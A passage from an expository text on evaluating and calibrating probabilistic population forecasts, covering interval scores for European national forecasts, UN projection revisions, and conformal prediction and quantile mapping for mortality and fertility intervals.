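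| 80% interval | Outcome year | Years ahead | Width | Miss | Interval score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, national forecast | 2011 | 15 | 9% | 1.4% | 0.23 | −3.8 |
| Norway, national forecast | 2018 | 22 | 15% | 4.2% | 0.56 | −1.5 |
| Norway, European project | 2018 | 15 | 6.5% | 4.5% | 0.51 | 2.1 |
| Netherlands, European project | 2018 | 15 | 5% | none | 0.05 | −7.1 |
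| France, European project, corrected | 2018 | 15 | 7% | none | 0.07 | −6.6 |

(Widths and misses are percentages of the expected population. Lower scores are better.)

Keilman concludes that the European project's forecast for Norway was better than the national one because its intervals were narrower, but the scores in the table suggest the opposite. Fifteen years ahead, the national forecast's interval score was less than half as large (lower is better). That comparison somewhat favours the national forecast, because its fifteenth year was 2011, when the surprise in migration had lasted only about six years, while the European forecast's was 2018, when it had lasted 13. In 2018 itself the interval scores were nearly equal, although the national forecast was made seven years earlier, and its Dawid–Sebastiani score was much better. The European forecast is clearly better only on the variance-based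 score and the modified interval score, which reward narrow intervals even when the outcome falls outside them.

Neither forecast did well. The upper end of the European project's interval for 2018 was about 220,000 people too low, in a country of 5.3 million.

The Dutch population was outside the intervals of both the European project's forecast and Statistics Netherlands' forecast for a few years, until 2011, and then returned to them. The project's demographers had claimed much more certainty, since their 80 per cent interval was narrower than Statistics Netherlands' 67 per cent interval. Their forecast scored slightly better in 2018, but the two forecasts' Dawid–Sebastiani scores were almost equal over most of the period.

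The European project's forecast for France left 467,000 people out of its jump-off population. This error mattered less as the forecast's intervals widened, and by 2019 the original forecast's Dawid–Sebastiani score was almost as good as that of Keilman's corrected version.

He also examined the forecasts for each age and sex in 2010, seven years ahead. In Norway, the best scores were for ages 10 to 19 and 55 to 74. Everyone in these groups was already alive when the forecast began, and few people of those ages migrate or die. The scores were worse for small children, young adults and the very old. They were also worse for men than for women after 75 and at the ages when people often migrate.

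*Forecasting Net Migration By Age* (2024) found a similar weakness for single age groups in a hold-out test on 2011–2020. When the simulations varied fertility, mortality and the total number of migrants, but not the migrants' ages, the intervals contained too few of the actual outcomes. Adding uncertainty about those ages raised the coverage considerably, but not to the stated level. An interval that is right for the total population may therefore be too narrow for a single age group, such as people aged 25 to 29, and planners often need forecasts by age.

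These published forecasts cover only three countries, and one event caused most of the Norwegian misses, so the comparison can't show how often 80 per cent intervals fail.

### The UN's forecasts since 2014

The UN's probabilistic forecasts are still new. Total population is a weak test of them over ten years, because most of the people counted at the end were already alive at the start, and the forecasts were designed to be most useful decades ahead. The UN's 2019 interval for world population in 2030, 8.5 to 8.6 billion, will provide a clear check in a few years.

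Fertility data give an early indication of the forecasts' accuracy. Ciganda and colleagues found 55 countries and territories where the total fertility rate (TFR) had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. More than half of them are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by then. The original recovery equation gave a country with a TFR of 1.3 in 2005–2010 only about a 7 per cent chance of being at 1.3 or lower in 2020–2025. The comparison is rough, because many of the 55 had not entered the recovery phase and the UN replaced the equation in 2012. But so many relapses would be very unlikely if that equation had been right.

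Revisions to the forecasts are another kind of evidence. In 2018 Liu and Raftery cited the UN's projection for 2100 as 11.2 billion people, with a 95 per cent interval of 9.5 to 13.2 billion. In the 2024 edition, the projection is 10.2 billion. That is still inside the 2018 range, but in about seven years the central projection has moved three-fifths of the way to the interval's lower end.

A sound forecast changes as new data arrive, but the changes should be in proportion to the uncertainty that the data resolve. The old interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.87 billion on the lower side. If seven years of new data resolved a tenth of the variance, the typical revision would be √0.1 × 0.87, or about 0.28 billion. The actual revision was nearly four times as large. Even if the new data resolved a third of the variance, it would be twice the typical size. Part of the revision came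 from changes to the models and to the estimates of past fertility. The interval made no allowance for these changes, although they also affected anyone using the forecast in 2018.

The disagreement about low fertility will also become testable. Of 130 countries and territories, 44 had a TFR below 1.5 in 2023. For 2038, the UN's central projections put 42 below that level, the spline model 50 and NeuralTFR 58. The 2038 results should show whether the UN's model still projects too much recovery, although a shock that affected many countries at once could make the comparison misleading.

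### The pandemic years

No mortality test described above goes beyond 2015, so none covers the COVID-19 pandemic. The interval widths in the earlier life expectancy test give a rough idea of how the intervals would have performed in the pandemic. For the first five-year period, the average 80 per cent interval extended 1.3 years either side of the centre, which corresponds to about 2.0 years for a 95 per cent interval.

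World life expectancy fell by 1.7 years between 2019 and 2021. A country with the same fall, where life expectancy had been rising by 0.2 years a year, would have been 2.1 years below its expected path in 2021, outside even the 95 per cent interval. But the model was built for five-year averages. If the shortfall was 1.0 year in 2020, 2.1 in 2021 and 0.9 in 2022, and then disappeared, the average for 2020–2024 would be 0.8 years below the expected path, well inside the 80 per cent interval.

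Whether the pandemic counts as a miss depends on whether the forecast is for a single year or a five-year period. The difference hardly matters to a pension fund, but a hospital planner needs the yearly figure. A test on 2021 alone would make almost any model of ordinary mortality look badly overconfident, because life expectancy fell in so many countries at once. A test on 2024, when world life expectancy had passed its 2019 level, might show no problem. Neither test would show how often such shocks occur, and a record that begins in 1950 contains only one of this size.

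### How wide the intervals for fertility should be

The tests of BayesTFR have found errors in the same directions. Fertility has tended to fall more slowly than forecast where it was high, and to end up lower than forecast where it was already low. Susmann and Alkema's test also found slower declines than forecast in Africa. The two errors partly cancel in the world total, but not in forecasts for individual countries such as Niger or Spain.

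The test results are less consistent on the width of the intervals, which forecasters disagreed about from the start. For European countries with low fertility, the European project's 80 per cent intervals for the TFR were about 1.7 children wide on average, compared with about 0.6 for bayesTFR's. Alkema and colleagues explained that the project had relied on the errors of old official forecasts, which had greatly underestimated how fast fertility would fall. They argued that their own method would have made much smaller errors and so should have narrower intervals.

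Their hold-out tests support the argument only in part. In the last five years of Ciganda and colleagues' test, the 80 per cent intervals for countries with fertility between 1.5 and 2.1 held 63 per cent of outcomes. If the errors were normal and centred on the forecast, the intervals would have to be 1.43 times as wide to hold 80 per cent. An interval of 0.6 children would then become one of about 0.9, still only half the width that the European project gave. The calculation is approximate, because the test reaches 15 years ahead and the widths above are for mid-century, but it suggests that the project's fertility intervals were too wide and that BayesTFR's are too narrow.

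The same European project's intervals for Norway's total population were far too narrow. Over 15 years, uncertainty about births has little effect on the total, while migration can add several per cent, so the project's wide intervals for fertility could not make up for its narrow ones for migration.

When most misses are on one side, it is better to shift the centre of the forecast before widening the intervals than to widen them alone. Suppose that 30 per cent of outcomes fall below an 80 per cent interval and 7 per cent above it, and that errors are normal. Widening alone would require intervals 1.43 times as wide. Lowering the centre by about 0.6 of the stated standard deviation reduces this to 1.28 times and also improves the central forecast.

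## Adjusting intervals that miss too often or too seldom

A hold-out test produces a list of forecast errors as well as a coverage figure. If 80 per cent intervals contained only 63 per cent of outcomes, the forecaster can use those errors to widen or shift the next set of intervals without changing the model. Demographers have for decades built intervals directly from the errors of old forecasts. Newer methods keep a statistical model's forecasts and adjust only the intervals around them.

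### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes from machine learning, where Vladimir Vovk and others developed it from the late 1990s. In the split version, the forecaster fits a model to one part of the data, forecasts the other part, and sorts the errors by size. Suppose that 19 held-out forecasts of the TFR, each made ten years ahead, missed by these amounts, ignoring the direction:

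0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, **0.28**, 0.33, 0.41, 0.60

To make an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α from n errors, the forecaster ranks the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 19 errors and an 80 per cent target, the rank is 0.8 × 20 = 16, and the 16th smallest error is 0.28. If the model's new forecast is 1.70, the interval is 1.70 ± 0.28, or 1.42 to 1.98.

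*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof that this works. The proof ranks the unknown error of the new forecast together with the 19 old ones, from smallest to largest. If the new error is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The interval contains the outcome whenever the new error is among the 16 smallest, so the probability is 16/20, or 80 per cent. With 20 old errors, the rule picks the 17th smallest, and the probability is 17/21, or about 81 per cent.

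The proof does not assume normal errors or a good model, though a poor model gets wide intervals. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that the procedure can calibrate any given forecasting method.

The number of errors limits the coverage a forecaster can guarantee. A 95 per cent interval needs at least 19 errors, and with exactly 19 it extends as far as the largest error, here 0.60. With 18, the rule would use the 19th smallest error, which does not exist, so no finite interval has the guarantee.

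The 80 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 19 errors the forecaster might have collected. If the errors collected happen to be unusually small, every later interval will be too narrow. For 95 per cent of such sets of 19, the true coverage lies between about 60 and 94 per cent. With 199 errors, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent.

### When the next error is different

The proof requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 errors is equally probable. Suppose that the 19 errors above came from successive years and grew steadily from 0.02 to 0.60. The interval would still be ± 0.28, because the calculation ignores the order of the errors, but the next error would probably be around 0.6 and fall outside it.

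Long horizons cause a related problem. Forecast errors are larger 20 years ahead than one year ahead, so a forecaster needs past errors at the same horizon. There are few of these, and most come from overlapping periods.

Using many countries gives more past errors, but it changes what the guarantee covers. If the 19 errors come from 19 countries in the 1990s, the interval should work for a twentieth country in the 1990s, but not necessarily for any country in the 2030s, because the old errors share the conditions of one decade. If the standard deviation of errors rises from 0.2 in one decade to 0.3 in the next, 80 per cent intervals based on the first decade will contain about 61 per cent of outcomes in the second.

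*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the simplest justification assumes the data used to fit the model are independent of the held-out data, but a country's fertility rates in neighbouring years are not independent. For dependent data, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) lowers the guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − α − η, where η allows for the dependence. This weaker guarantee is useful only if η is small.

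One remedy is to revise the width of the intervals as new data arrive. *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (2026), which forecasts death rates in Japanese regions, finds that split conformal intervals can do worse at longer horizons, and also uses a sequential version that updates the width in this way. Updating helps with forecasts for next year, but a forecaster who publishes a 30-year forecast has to wait 30 years for the first error at that horizon.

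Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to all cases together, not to each group. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how election forecasts trained mostly on urban counties can have intervals that contain too few rural results. Likewise, a single correction for all countries would leave BayesTFR's intervals almost unchanged, so those for countries that start with 1.5 to 2.1 children per woman would still be too narrow. A forecaster could correct that group separately, but would have fewer errors on which to base the correction.

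### Deaths by age in Japan, Australia and Canada

The intervals from a mortality model can be wrong because the model is wrong, or because the forecaster chose it for fitting the past well. *Conformal prediction for functional time series* (Shang, 2026) gives these as reasons to prefer conformal intervals for death rates by age.

Shang and Haberman (2025), in *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths*, compared such intervals with intervals corrected another way. They divided Japanese data for 1975–2022 into three blocks of 16 years, one for fitting the models, one for measuring the models' errors, and one for testing the corrected intervals. The third block let them test each correction on data that had not been used to make it.

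Their own method calculates the standard deviation of the errors at each age and horizon in the middle block. It then finds one multiple of those standard deviations that makes the intervals contain the stated share of outcomes in that block. The table gives average coverage in the last block for forecasts up to 15 years ahead, using the type of model that generally did best.

| Correction | Women, 80% | Men, 80% | Women, 95% | Men, 95% |
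|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned multiple | 86% | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Split conformal | 78% | 71% | 87% | 78% |

The conformal intervals missed too often partly because they were based on too few past errors. Shang and Haberman set the width separately at each age, using 16 errors one year ahead and only two errors 15 years ahead, always fewer than the 19 that a 95 per cent interval requires. If each interval had extended to the largest past error, and the errors had been exchangeable, the average coverage over the 15 horizons would have been 87 per cent, which is almost exactly what the women's intervals reached.

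The tuned multiple suffers from the same shortage. For 80 per cent intervals for men, it is 1.55 one year ahead, fairly close to the 1.28 that suits normal errors, but 6.0 ten years ahead and 11.8 after 15. A standard deviation calculated from two neighbouring years is often tiny, because both forecasts miss by similar amounts, so the multiple has to be very large to compensate. Neither method was consistently better on the interval score.

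Using longer records, Shang and Haberman compared their method with parametric intervals, which come from the model's equations and an assumption of normal errors. They tuned the multiple on data from 1977–1998 for Australia and 1979–2000 for Canada, then tested it on the following 22 years.

| Coverage of 80% intervals for death rates | Parametric | Tuned multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Australian women | 55% | 82% |
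| Australian men | 42% | 94% |
| Canadian women | 49% | 74% |
| Canadian men | 36% | 81% |

(These are for death rates smoothed across ages. With unsmoothed rates, the parametric intervals held 44 to 69 per cent.)

The correction greatly improved the intervals in all four cases, but it made those for Australian men much too wide, evidently because the model had made larger errors for them in 1977–1998 than in 1999–2020. A correction based on one period's errors can make the intervals too wide when the next period is easier to forecast.

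Shang has also built intervals using a model of deaths by age. The method draws past errors in the model's components at random, adds them to the forecast, and repeats this 1,000 times. It allows for more sources of error than a parametric formula but does not adjust the intervals to measured coverage.

### Why one factor cannot mend two intervals

The simplest correction multiplies the width of every interval by the same number. In *Multi-dimensional Mortality*, Clark (2026) forecast life expectancy for the countries in the Human Mortality Database, up to 15 years ahead from six starting years between 1960 and 2010. The test compared the forecasts with 1,934 outcomes, excluding years of war and pandemic. Before correction, the 95 per cent intervals contained 86.9 per cent of outcomes and the 80 per cent intervals 75.7 per cent.

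Clark divided each error by the standard deviation the model gave for it. If those figures had been right, the ratios would have had a standard deviation of about 1. It was actually 1.57, so Clark multiplied all the interval widths by 1.57.

| Interval | Distance from centre to end, in stated standard deviations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, original | 1.28 | 75.7% |
| 95%, original | 1.96 | 86.9% |
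| 80%, widened | 2.01 | 87.3% |
| 95%, widened | 3.08 | 93.7% |

The widened 80 per cent interval is almost the same as the original 95 per cent interval, so it holds almost the same share of outcomes. By interpolation between the rows, an interval that held 80 per cent of outcomes would extend about 1.5 stated standard deviations on each side, so the 80 per cent interval needs widening by a factor of about 1.2. The 95 per cent interval needs a factor above 1.57.

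The two factors differ because the errors have heavy tails. If the errors had been normal with a standard deviation 1.57 times the stated one, the original 80 per cent intervals would have contained only 59 per cent of outcomes. Most errors were much smaller than this standard deviation, which a few very large errors had raised.

A planner who relies on the upper end of the widened intervals will guard too heavily against a shortage. If the misses are evenly split between too high and too low, the published 90th percentile is really about the 94th, and a plan based on it treats a shortage as about 15 times as bad as a surplus, instead of nine times.

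Clark found the same pattern with a different model in *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026). The test covered 9,507 outcomes up to 50 years ahead, with each country forecast by a model fitted only to the other countries. Clark subtracted the average error at each horizon and widened the intervals by a factor of 1.487. The 95 per cent intervals then held 94.9 per cent of outcomes, but the 80 per cent intervals held 89.3 per cent. In both papers Clark calculated the factor from the same errors used to measure coverage, so the intervals would probably fit new outcomes somewhat less well.

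### Quantile mapping

Quantile mapping avoids the problem by correcting each percentile separately. The forecaster finds where past outcomes fell in the stated distributions and replaces each stated percentile with the one that matches those outcomes.

This table gives the stated percentiles that two of the made-up forecasters from the table of percentile histograms should have published in place of the usual three. One forecaster stated a standard deviation two-thirds of the true one, and the other put the centre half a standard deviation too high.

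| Percentile wanted | Stated spread too narrow | Centre too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2.7th | 3.7th |
| 50th | 50th | 31st |
| 90th | 97.3rd | 78th |

The mapping moves both ends of the overconfident forecaster's interval outwards. It moves all three of the biased forecaster's percentiles down, which widening the interval symmetrically can't do.

*Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors* (Duerst, Schöley and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to fertility in Finland, where the TFR fell to a record low of 1.26 in 2023. It uses two scenario models. In the postponement model, the average age at childbirth rises more and more slowly and levels off near 33 by 2050. Fertility then recovers, because the delay had lowered it only temporarily. In the frozen-rates model, birth rates at each age stay at their 2023 level apart from random errors.

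To correct the postponement model, they first used it to forecast past fertility in Finland, Sweden and Norway, basing each forecast on 30 years of data. They recorded each error as the logarithm of the ratio of observed to forecast TFR. They then fitted a smooth distribution to the errors, allowing it to be lopsided but not allowing its spread to shrink as the forecast horizon lengthened.

Suppose that at some horizon this distribution has a 10th percentile of −0.30, a median of −0.08 and a 90th percentile of 0.05, and the central forecast is 1.60. The corrected percentiles are 1.60 × e^−0.30 = 1.19, 1.60 × e^−0.08 = 1.48 and 1.60 × e^0.05 = 1.68. If one of the 5,000 simulated trajectories is at the 90th percentile of the original forecast that year, the computer moves it to 1.68.

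The mapping keeps every trajectory's rank in each year, so it produces complete paths that a pension model can use, whereas conformal intervals give only a lower and an upper limit for each year. But the mapping corrects each year separately. How long a trajectory stays high or low still depends on the original model, so an interval for total births over 20 years could remain wrong.

The corrected forecasts did much better in the check on past data, which looked up to 47 years ahead.

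| Model | Coverage, 80% | Interval score, 80% | Coverage, 95% | Average width, 95% | Interval score, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement, original | 47% | 1.26 | 73% | 0.77 | 2.38 |
| Postponement, corrected | 75% | 0.74 | 91% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Frozen rates, original | 70% | 0.87 | 82% | 0.73 | 1.59 |

(Lower scores are better.)

The corrected intervals contained more of the actual outcomes than the originals, even though they were narrower on average. The originals were too narrow in the early years, too wide in later years, and centred too high.

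The check was less independent than it looks. For Finland and Sweden, Duerst and colleagues measured errors on 1974–2020 and 1975–2021, then tested on 1976–2022, so only one year of outcomes was new. Denmark was the only country they left out of the correction entirely. They also corrected only the postponement model. Before correction it had scored worse than the frozen rates, so the scores do not show whether the theory about postponement adds anything when both models are corrected for past errors.

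For 2070, the correction lowers the median forecast of Finland's total fertility rate from 1.56 to 1.44 and changes the 95 per cent interval from 1.20–2.03 to about 1.1–1.7. The corrected forecast gives a 14 per cent chance that fertility will be below its 2023 level. The median is lower because the model's past forecasts tended to be too high, and Duerst and colleagues expect this to continue.

### Weekly deaths and the seasons

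In the winter of 2022–2023, journalists asked two demographers whether it was significant that deaths in Germany were about 10 per cent above the expected number. The answer depends on how far off such forecasts usually are. Duerst and Schöley (2024), in *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, measured this for 23 European countries by repeatedly using five years of weekly deaths to forecast the next two years, over a period starting around 2000. They fitted a skewed distribution to the errors, with a spread that varied over the year, and compared the resulting intervals with commonly used parametric ones.

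| 95% intervals | Whole year | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric, coverage | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| From past errors, coverage | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Parametric, interval score | 0.365 | 0.553 | 0.376 | 0.287 | 0.248 |
| From past errors, interval score | 0.346 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.310 | 0.241 |

The parametric intervals have better coverage over the whole year, but only because being too narrow in winter, when influenza is unpredictable, is offset by being too wide in autumn. The intervals from past errors have better interval scores in every season except summer. Duerst and Schöley also tried using the raw percentiles of the errors without a smooth distribution, but those intervals contained only 86 per cent of outcomes, probably because they fit random variation in the calibration data too closely.

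The choice of interval changes how large an excess of deaths must be to count as unusual. In France, the chance that a winter week without a pandemic has at least 10 per cent more deaths than expected can reach 20 per cent, while in spring it is close to zero. With the parametric intervals, an excess of 8 to 12 per cent would count as unusual in most countries at any time of year. With the intervals from past errors, the threshold reaches 16 per cent in some weeks and is higher still in small populations such as Luxembourg's.

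Errors in weekly forecasts also add up. Cortes, Diaz and colleagues (2026) found that 95 per cent intervals from the World Health Organization's method for total excess deaths over 24 months covered as little as 30 per cent of outcomes. With the original intervals, 41 of 51 American jurisdictions had significantly more excess deaths than reported COVID-19 deaths. Correcting the intervals using forecasts of earlier years reduced that number to 22. In Europe, the number fell from 13 of 30 countries to 6.

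### Correcting the intervals or changing the model

Cortes and colleagues offer both a correction that works with any model and two new versions of the World Health Organization's model whose intervals have close to the stated coverage without the correction. The correction takes much less work, but they say it fixes coverage only on average across places and periods.

When Liu and Raftery allowed for errors in past fertility data, the coverage of BayesTFR's 80 per cent intervals rose from 74 to 80 per cent. If errors are normal, widening every interval by 14 per cent would have raised overall coverage by the same amount. But that would have widened the intervals for Sweden and Nigeria by the same percentage, whereas Liu and Raftery's change to the model widened intervals where the data were poor.

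Between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman, most of the outcomes outside BayesTFR's intervals fell below them, which calls for a change to the model too. For the neural network and the spline regression, Ciganda and colleagues found more outcomes above the intervals than below. A symmetric correction would widen all three models' intervals on both sides, and BayesTFR would still forecast a recovery too early. Quantile mapping would lower BayesTFR's forecasts but wouldn't explain why they were too high, so forecasters wouldn't know when to stop lowering them.

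Corrections also lack data at long horizons. If a model needs 30 years of data, the UN's series is long enough to measure its errors only up to about 45 years ahead. Beyond that, the forecaster has to assume how errors grow. Clark's second paper assumes that their standard deviation grows with the square root of time, which suits a random walk but not fertility that settles around a long-run level.

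A model that fits past data better can still forecast badly if the past was unusual. BayesTFR's forecasts of fertility recovery are based on past rises that often did not last, while the Finnish correction could turn out too low. If delayed births arrive in the 2030s and 2040s, the original median of 1.56 may be closer to the actual rate than the corrected 1.44.

Duerst and Schöley defend the use of past errors by citing the demographer Juha Alho and colleagues, who argue that anyone who expects future errors to be different should explain why. This is reasonable for forecasts of next winter's deaths, since there are about 20 earlier winters to compare with. For Finnish fertility in 2070, there are only a few overlapping forecasts of that length, all made in the 1970s, so a forecaster has more reason to doubt that similar errors will recur.
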